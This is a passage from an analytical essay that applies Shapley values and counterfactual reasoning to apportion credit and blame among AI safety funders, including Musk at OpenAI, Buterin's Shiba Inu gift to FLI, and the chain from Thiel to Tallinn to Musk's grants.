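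OpenAI also argues that broad access to its tools benefits the public. Its lawyer said in closing arguments that its nonprofit now had roughly $200 billion in assets (KTVU, *Live updates*). If the nonprofit spends that money well, some of the good from the original donations is still to come.

Because these incentives are so strong, it is hard to blame OpenAI for the whole race, but it could still have made the race start sooner or go faster. We should therefore count only the extra harm OpenAI caused, not all the harm AI might do.

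Suppose OpenAI did 100 units of good through useful products and safety research, and the race did 300 units of harm. Musk's share is 15% in the middle row of the table, with the founding team included. If we apply that share to both the good and the harm, the result depends on who caused the race.

| Who caused the race | Harm assigned to OpenAI | Musk's net credit |
|---|---|---|
| It needed only OpenAI | 300 | −30 |
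| OpenAI or Google could each have caused it alone | 150 | −7.5 |
| It would have happened without OpenAI, which added nothing | 0 | +15 |

The second row works like the earlier example of the ten GPT-2 releases. The Shapley value gives each company half the harm, and we give Musk 15% of OpenAI's half. His share of OpenAI is the same in all three rows, but his net credit changes from negative to positive. For anyone who cares mainly about safety, the cause of the race therefore matters more than whether Musk's share is 15% or 35%.

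Musk can't easily claim credit for most of OpenAI's value while rejecting the same share of responsibility for any harm. OpenAI gained most of that value after he left, through the same products that critics blame for speeding up the AI race. The September 2017 call notes show him planning a move from a nonprofit to some kind of for-profit company with a philanthropic purpose, which makes it harder for him to argue that he gave to a nonprofit and objected to what it became.

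If Good Ventures paid its full $30 million, it supplied up to about 23% of the donations, so dividing blame by dollars would give it nearly as much as Musk. Its Shapley value might be much lower, because it joined after OpenAI had opened and other donors might have given the money instead. Parfit's point about what people could have known also matters. A donor in 2015 had good reason to hope that a nonprofit competitor to Google would make AI safer, while a donor in 2018 who knew about the founders' plans to raise billions had more warning of a race.

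## What credit is due for Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute?

On paper, Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI was worth about 50 times all the donations FLI had previously received. Buterin hadn't asked for the coins he gave, and they raised far more than he expected. How much credit he is due therefore depends partly on whether donors should be credited for what they meant to do or only for what happened.

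### How the gift came about

Shiba Inu is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that starts as a joke. Its creator, known only as Ryoshi, launched it in August 2020 and gave half of the supply to Buterin. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) quotes Ryoshi's prediction that the coin would grow as long as Buterin didn't sell. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026) describes the gift as marketing that let the creators advertise that Buterin owned half of the coins.

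By the spring of 2021 his coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected the price to collapse and hurried to get rid of them. He phoned his stepmother in Canada and had her read out a 78-digit number from a paper in his closet, which he combined with a second number he had with him. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He then split the remaining coins between FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for COVID-19 relief in India.

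Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its half, because the market for the coin was thin. The head of the exchange Crypto.com warned that the market couldn't absorb so many coins, and the price fell by 33% after Buterin's gift to the Indian fund.

### What the coins raised

InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, puts the gift's nominal value at $665.8 million. FLI reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, according to tax filings collected by ProPublica. FLI owned only $2.4 million before the gift, so nearly all of that loss must have come from the coins or from whatever FLI bought with them. Subtracting the loss from the nominal value leaves about $542 million, which fits Buterin's recollection that FLI cashed out roughly $500 million.

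FLI lost more the next year, according to Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nominal value of the gift | $665.8 million |
| Loss on sales, 2021 | −$123.6 million |
| Investment losses, 2022 | −$150.8 million |
| Left to spend | $391.4 million |

The accounts don't show which investments lost money in 2022. If FLI still held some of the coins when the year began, the sale raised less than $542 million.

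FLI also recorded $372.7 million in grants in 2022, but much of this money went to related organizations. It used $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation. The foundation's 2022 tax filing, reproduced by Siviq, lists four directors, all of whom also sit on FLI's board. Kindora, a database of grantmakers, lists another $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation, which is also related to FLI. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but together they far exceed what FLI gave away that year, and Lightcone's filing shows that it received its money in 2022. The other grants Kindora lists account for little of the remaining $185 million or so from 2022.

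Lightcone has since sent some of the money back. It gave FLI $21.05 million in 2024, and FLI's *Financial Statements* show another $45.2 million in 2025, which was 99% of FLI's income. Anyone who adds up FLI's contributions over the years will count this $66.2 million twice, first as Buterin's and then as Lightcone's. Lightcone's Shapley value is close to zero, because FLI could have kept the money and spent it directly.

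FLI's own grants include $365,000 to BERI for its collaboration with CHAI and $161,865 to Good Ventures for an AI fellowship program. Some of Buterin's money may therefore appear elsewhere under the names of BERI or even Moskovitz and Tuna.

### The coin's makers, buyers and sellers

Buterin would not have had the coins to give without Ryoshi, and the money came from the people who bought them. Some of those buyers lost money when the price fell, so a full estimate of the good the gift did should subtract any losses that FLI's sales caused them.

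If Buterin, Ryoshi and the buyers were all necessary, the Shapley value gives each a third of the $542 million, or about $181 million. This is a reasonable measure of what the gift depended on, but it is absurd as praise, because Ryoshi wanted publicity and the buyers wanted a profit. A calculation of whom to thank should include only people who were trying to help.

FLI's staff were trying to help, and they sold the coins for more than 20 times the top of Buterin's range. If an ordinary seller would have raised $25 million, the staff's skill accounts for the other $517 million, and their Shapley value is half of that, or 48% of the total. But Buterin says that CryptoRelief managed a similar sale with its half, which suggests that he had underestimated the market and that other competent sellers could have done nearly as well as FLI. If an ordinary seller would have raised $500 million, the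 FLI staff's share falls to 4%.

A few people also tried to persuade Buterin to give the coins away. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion* describes a Facebook discussion in May 2021 in which Greg Colbourn suggested contacting Buterin. Another member advised against doing so publicly, in case it alerted the market, and a third wrote to Buterin's father. If they raised the chance of the FLI gift by one percentage point, they increased the expected donation by about $5.4 million. Colbourn wasn't sure they could claim any credit, and Buterin had his own reasons to sell quickly.

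### Does it matter that Buterin expected much less?

The difference Buterin's gift made doesn't depend on what he expected. No other donor was likely to give FLI anything close to this amount. Open Philanthropy's four general support grants to FLI from 2017 to 2020 totaled $626,000.

By Parfit's standard, we assess Buterin's judgment by what he had reason to believe. He had reason to believe he was giving $10 million to $25 million, in coins that had cost him nothing, to an organization whose plans he had seen. That was a good decision, but it doesn't show the judgment we would expect from someone who had knowingly given away half a billion dollars.

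Even so, his range may understate what he could reasonably have hoped for. If he had allowed a 5% chance that the coins would raise $500 million, that chance alone would have been worth $25 million, as much as the top of his range. He also acted quickly when the coins could have lost most of their value, and he could have kept the proceeds.

Intention therefore affects how much we should admire the donor, but not how much the gift achieved. A ranking of funders by impact should use the full amount. Someone choosing a person to manage a grant budget should give much more weight to the $10 million to $25 million.

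### The disagreement over FLI's direction

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from some of FLI's work. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, he was responding to posts that used the gift to connect him with FLI's policy positions.

Buterin recalled that FLI had shown him a roadmap covering AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, along with projects to promote peace and help people find the truth. He said FLI had since turned to "cultural and political action as a primary method". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he thought large political campaigns could have authoritarian results or provoke a backlash.

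Buterin also objected on technical grounds to FLI's main approach to biological risk, which was to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-making equipment so that they would refuse dangerous requests. He called this fragile, because users can get around such safeguards or retrain the models. He feared it would lead to a ban on open-source AI and then to support for a single trusted company that dominates everyone else. He added that regulation usually exempts national security agencies, and that these agencies are often a source of the danger.

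He did praise FLI's research on preventing concentrations of power and a "pro-human AI declaration" that had attracted support from across the political spectrum. He also reported that FLI explained the change by saying AI was advancing quickly and somebody had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies. Malwa notes that FLI did not immediately answer a request for comment.

FLI's accounts partly support his description. Its *Audited Financial Statements* show that marketing and communications spending rose from $961,000 in 2023 to $5.8 million in 2025, but grants still made up more than half of its spending in 2025. Parts of the original roadmap also went ahead. Kindora's list of grants includes more than $8 million for the Improve the News Foundation, which works on truth-finding tools, and $619,861 for university research on the consequences of nuclear war. Some of the other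 grants paid for advocacy, so the marketing budget alone doesn't measure the change.

Buterin and FLI agree that his unconditional gift gives him no control over any of this, and FLI's auditors found no donor restrictions on its assets at the end of 2025. This is a good reason not to attribute FLI's positions to him.

If a campaign needed both Buterin's money and the directors' decision to run it, the Shapley value gives each side half of the outcome, whether good or bad. Buterin would then get credit for a successful campaign even if he had opposed it. But the directors should bear more of the blame for a harmful one, because they chose it and had heard his concerns several times.

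Buterin's low estimate of what the gift would raise also gave him little reason to insist on conditions, because a change of strategy at FLI would have affected public policy much less if it had raised only $25 million. A donor who knew that the gift would raise $542 million would have had good reason to ask for some.

### What the gift displaced

Other donors now give FLI very little. The table leaves out money from Lightcone and $4.25 million in donated investments that FLI did not include in its reported income for 2023.

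| Period | Income from other donors |
|---|---|
| 2014–2020, yearly average | $1.93 million |
| 2022 | $22,000 |
| 2023 | $625,000 |
| 2024 | $87,000 |
| 2025 | $37,000 |

FLI itself gives a figure of $85,000 for individual and new donors in 2024. In 2023, one person supplied $600,000 of the total.

If other donors had kept giving at the earlier average, FLI would have received about $6.9 million more from 2022 to 2025. That average may be too high a baseline, because it may include some of Musk's money for research grants. Contributions to FLI had already fallen to $482,000 in 2020, the year before Buterin's gift. If other donors' giving is measured against the 2020 level instead, the shortfall is about $1.2 million.

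Donors may have decided that FLI no longer needed them, which would be crowding out in the usual sense. Open Philanthropy's most recent general support grant to FLI was in 2020, which fits this explanation. But FLI also had little reason to ask. Its website describes "limited fundraising" in 2025, while its audited accounts report no fundraising activities. I think reduced fundraising explains most of the fall, as it did in the study that Blattman summarized, although we can't tell how many large donors would have given if asked.

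Buterin's credit hardly depends on which of these explanations is right. Even the higher estimate of the lost donations is less than 2% of the $391 million that FLI had left to spend. Some of those donors probably gave the money to other safety organizations, which would make the field's loss even smaller.

A better test may come when FLI needs money again. Lightcone held $147.7 million at the end of 2022 and had returned at least $66 million to FLI by the end of 2025. Without investment gains or new money, the rest would last less than two years at the 2025 rate. If FLI then asks widely for donations and receives them, that would suggest it had mainly stopped asking. The unexplained $185 million could delay this test if some of it is also in reserve.

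### Credit for the years before and after 2021

Dividing credit for all of FLI's work through 2021 in proportion to dollars donated would give Buterin about 97% of it. He would get most of the credit for the 2015 research grants, which FLI awarded six years before he gave anything.

The Shapley value avoids this mistake if we assess each period separately. Buterin's gift added nothing to FLI's work from 2014 to 2020, whichever other donors we include, so his share of the credit for that work is zero. A later gift can earn credit for earlier work if people did the work in the hope of a reward, but nobody at FLI could have been counting on a gift of Shiba Inu coins before August 2020, when the coin was created.

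FLI's founders and early donors can claim some of the credit for what the gift paid for, because they built the organization that showed Buterin a roadmap and was able to sell the coins. How much they can claim depends on where he would have sent the coins if FLI had never existed.

Suppose the work that the gift paid for is worth 100 units, and the founders and early donors count as one contributor. If Buterin would otherwise have let the coins become worthless, each side gets 50 units of credit. But he was giving to several charities that week, including MIRI, so he would probably have found another recipient. If that recipient would have produced 60 units, Buterin gets 80 and the founders and early donors get 20. If it would have produced 90, Buterin gets 95 and they get 5.

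The second figure may suit someone who values pandemic relief as highly as FLI's work. Someone who cares mainly about AI safety should lean toward the first, because the other half of the coins went to pandemic relief in India. Even 5% of the $391 million is almost $20 million, more than all the donations FLI received in its first seven years.

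## Did the early funders bring in the later ones?

Jaan Tallinn is the obvious funder to have replaced Peter Thiel's early gifts to MIRI, but MIRI introduced him to AI safety. If early gifts helped bring in later funders in this way, then without those gifts the later funders might not have been there to replace them.

### The links between funders

The table traces this influence from Thiel to Open Philanthropy. A link is "documented" if someone involved described it or records show it, "plausible" if the dates and contacts fit but other causes could explain the result, and "guessed" if there is no direct evidence.

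| Earlier step | Later step | Did one lead to the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel's gifts to MIRI | Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays of 2006–2009 | Plausible |
| Yudkowsky's writing | Tallinn's interest in AI safety | Documented |
| Tallinn's interest | The Cambridge center (CSER) and FLI's 2015 conference | Documented |
| The conference | Musk's $10 million pledge | Plausible |
| Musk's pledge | Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant to FLI | Documented |
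| MIRI and Oxford's FHI | Open Philanthropy's wider interest in AI | Plausible |
| Thiel's gifts | Most of the later funding | Guessed |

According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn had cashed in his Skype shares and was looking for something to do when he found Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. He wrote a program to collect the rest of Yudkowsky's writing and spent most of a year reading it. In March 2009 they talked for four hours in a California cafe, after which Tallinn wrote MIRI a check for $5,000.

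Kahn writes instead that Tallinn's investment in DeepMind first made him worry about AI, but the dates rule this out. In a talk at FLI's 2015 conference, Tallinn said that he first approached Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in early 2011.

Thiel's part in this is less certain. Yudkowsky wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, almost a decade before Thiel gave MIRI anything, so Tallinn could have found it without Thiel's money. That money may have mattered more for the rest of Tallinn's reading, because it helped pay Yudkowsky while he was writing. In his talk, Tallinn mentioned that Thiel was already MIRI's biggest donor, but he didn't give this as a reason for taking MIRI seriously. He said he judges logical arguments regardless of who makes them.

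Tallinn then set out to persuade other people. In an essay republished by CSER, the philosopher Huw Price recalls sharing a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who thought an AI accident was as likely to kill him as heart disease or cancer. The Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price* traces Price's interest in threats to human survival to this chance meeting. Tallinn later put nearly $200,000 into starting CSER, but he spent almost nothing to interest Price in the problem. He relied on his reputation from Skype, so counting him only as a funder leaves out much of what he did.

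The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) dates the conference to January 2–5, and Musk announced his pledge on January 15. He said he was giving because leading researchers were calling AI safety important, which fits the open letter that followed the conference. But Musk was already an adviser to CSER, and Kahn reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had influenced him, so he might well have given to the field without the conference, though perhaps later or to someone other than FLI.

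Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to the older organizations. GiveWell disclosed in 2015 that Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, was working there as a research analyst. Nick Beckstead, who took part in decisions about the FLI grant, had worked at FHI and was still a research associate there. Two other analysts shared a house with MIRI's new director, Nate Soares.

GiveWell listed these ties as possible conflicts of interest. They don't prove that MIRI or FHI persuaded anyone. Holden Karnofsky had studied MIRI closely years earlier and declined to recommend it. MIRI and FHI more likely had an effect by training people in the subject, which let Open Philanthropy hire staff who already knew it.

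### How far Thiel's influence reached

Tallinn could have replaced Thiel as a funder in 2011, but in 2006 he had not yet read the essay. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Tallinn would have become interested in AI safety without Thiel, and an 80% chance that, if interested, he would have covered a gap left by Thiel. The chance of a replacement is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, not 80%.

The effect could also have passed from Tallinn to other funders. Consider a chain with three links, in which Thiel's gifts help to bring in Tallinn, Tallinn pays for the conference, and the conference leads to Musk's pledge. Each later step might have happened by another route:

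- a is the chance that Tallinn would have become a funder without Thiel.
- b is the chance that the conference would have happened without Tallinn.
- c is the chance that Musk would have made his pledge without the conference.

Suppose Tallinn's other gifts are worth 40 units, the conference 10 and Musk's grants 50. If any step happens, by whatever route, the steps after it follow. The field then loses Musk's grants only if all three alternative routes fail, which gives:

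Thiel's difference through the chain = (1 − a) × 40 + (1 − a)(1 − b) × 10 + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) × 50

| | Few other routes | Middle | Many other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn without Thiel (a) | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Conference without Tallinn (b) | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Musk without the conference (c) | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that Musk's pledge depended on Thiel | 29% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Thiel's difference, out of 100 | 42.9 | 16.5 | 4.6 |

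These figures are in addition to whatever Thiel's money achieved directly at MIRI. The probabilities are judgments. The middle value for Tallinn is high because the essay was already online, and the middle value for Musk reflects his other contacts with the subject.

In the middle column, 12 of Thiel's 16.5 units come from Tallinn's own gifts and only 3 from Musk's, so Thiel's influence fades quickly along the chain. The result depends most on a, which affects every term. Lowering a from 70% to 40% while keeping the other two fixed doubles Thiel's difference to 33 units.

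Multiplying the chances assumes that the alternative routes are independent, which is probably wrong. For example, if Yudkowsky had stopped writing in 2006, Tallinn would have been harder to reach, and some of the people who could have organized a conference without him might have been too. If the routes in the middle column failed together as often as those probabilities allow, the chance of losing everything would be 30%, and Thiel's difference would be 30 instead of 16.5.

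### Would the field have arisen anyway?

The opposing view is that rich donors would have discovered AI safety by the mid-2010s regardless of who had funded MIRI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014. DeepMind was making rapid progress, and deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind modern AI, was improving broadly. On this view, the early money helped the field start sooner, but the field would have existed without it.

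Some of the evidence supports this. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says Thiel had stopped investing in the company by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream. Musk's account of OpenAI also leaves out the early safety donors. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced the whole story to Google co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist".

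Investors' interest in AI didn't automatically produce donors to AI safety. According to Fortune (2025), Sam Altman told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to build it. In *Jaan Tallinn*, an episode of the Manifold podcast, the host remarked that very few people, even billionaires, were seriously trying to save the world. Tallinn replied that he was surprised how few there were.

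DeepMind is also a poor example of an independent cause. Another *Book Review* of Mallaby's history, on the blog Millicosm, describes how the company found its first investor. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg went to the Singularity Summit, which Thiel had helped start. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Tallinn later invested and joined the board, where he and Luke Nosek of Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, argued for safety. Tallinn credited DeepMind with an instrumental role in organizing the 2015 conference, so even that route to Musk depended partly on the early funders.

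Deep learning and Bostrom's book make it likely that some wealthy people would have taken up AI safety by about 2016 even without the early safety donors, though not necessarily the same people or on the same scale. Universities and large companies were developing neural networks without any help from those donors, and Bostrom's institute had opened with James Martin's money.

If so, most of the early funders' effect may have come from making the work happen sooner. In the middle column, 83.5 of the 100 units would have arisen without Thiel. If arriving late would have reduced the value of that work by a tenth, the difference he made would rise by about 8 units, to 25. If it would have reduced the value by a quarter, the increase would be 21 units, more than the 16.5 that would never have existed without him. A quarter is probably too high, because some of the other routes, such as Tallinn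 finding the essay by himself, involved no delay.

### How far back should credit go?

If Thiel deserves credit for Tallinn's gifts, then Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay, and eBay, which made Tallinn rich by buying Skype, seem to deserve it too. Suppose Musk, the conference organizers, Tallinn and Thiel were all necessary for Musk's grants. Each then has a Shapley value of 25 out of 100. Adding Yudkowsky lowers each share to 20, adding eBay as well lowers it to 16.7, and a long enough list brings every share close to zero.

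The shares behave much better when each step could have happened another way. With the middle values above, there is a 60% chance that the grants needed only Musk, a 20% chance that they needed Musk and the organizers, a 14% chance that they needed Tallinn too, and a 6% chance that they needed all four. Dividing the credit equally within each case and averaging gives:

| Contributor | Share of the credit for Musk's grants |
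|---|---|
| Musk | 76.2 |
| Conference organizers | 16.2 |
| Tallinn | 6.2 |
| Thiel | 1.5 |

We can reasonably stop tracing credit back once the next person's share is smaller than the likely error in the others. If we lower our estimate of the chance that Musk would have given without the conference from 60% to 50%, his share falls by 6 units, which is four times Thiel's entire share. It therefore makes little sense to go back further than Tallinn for this set of grants, though Thiel is still worth including for Tallinn's own gifts because he is only one step away from them.

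Praise should stop at a different point, because people can have effects they never intended. Tallinn deliberately used his money and reputation to win over philosophers and AI companies, so he has a good claim to some credit for what they did next. Nothing suggests that Thiel was trying to recruit Tallinn. Thiel has since turned against the cause. Gizmodo quotes him as saying in September 2025 that the Antichrist of this century is a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. His early gifts may still have helped bring in Tallinn, but we have little reason to thank him for that.

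Whichever rule we choose should also apply to harm. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. If early funders take credit for Musk's research grants because they supported the people who influenced him, they should also accept some responsibility for DeepMind and OpenAI, which drew on the same people. If those companies made AI more dangerous, the early funders' net credit could be negative.

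### Funders who fail together

Funders who share a source of wealth may all lose it at once, as MIRI's cryptocurrency donors could in a slump. Tallinn, who was one of those donors, told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency.

Suppose three donors could replace a missing gift, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one replaces it is 87.5%. Suppose instead that all three hold the same kind of asset, and that in 30% of years its price crashes and none of them can give. To keep an overall chance of 50%, each donor must give in about 71% of the other years. If their decisions in those years are still independent, the chance that at least one gives falls to 68% overall.

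That 68% combines a 98% chance in good years with no chance in a crash. Looking back, we usually know which kind of year it was, so a cryptocurrency gift made during a boom was easier to replace than the average suggests. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to MIRI was probably harder to replace, because cryptocurrency prices had fallen and Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Facebook.

Shared advisers can have the same effect. In 2015 Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the first-round applications for Musk's money, and Open Philanthropy believed that ten of them advanced only because Amodei supported them. An applicant who failed to convince him could lose out with both funders. If every funder asks the same few experts, a mistaken rejection may leave a good organization with no backers, even when there seem to be many possible donors.

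More of the field's money now depends on AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. Tallinn is exposed to the same risk. *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (International Business Times, 2026) describes him as an investor in Anthropic, the AI company Amodei now runs, and reports that he wants a moratorium on developing the most advanced models. A moratorium would probably lower the value of shares in AI companies, leaving many safety donors with less to give at the same time. A donor whose wealth came from another industry would then be very hard to replace.
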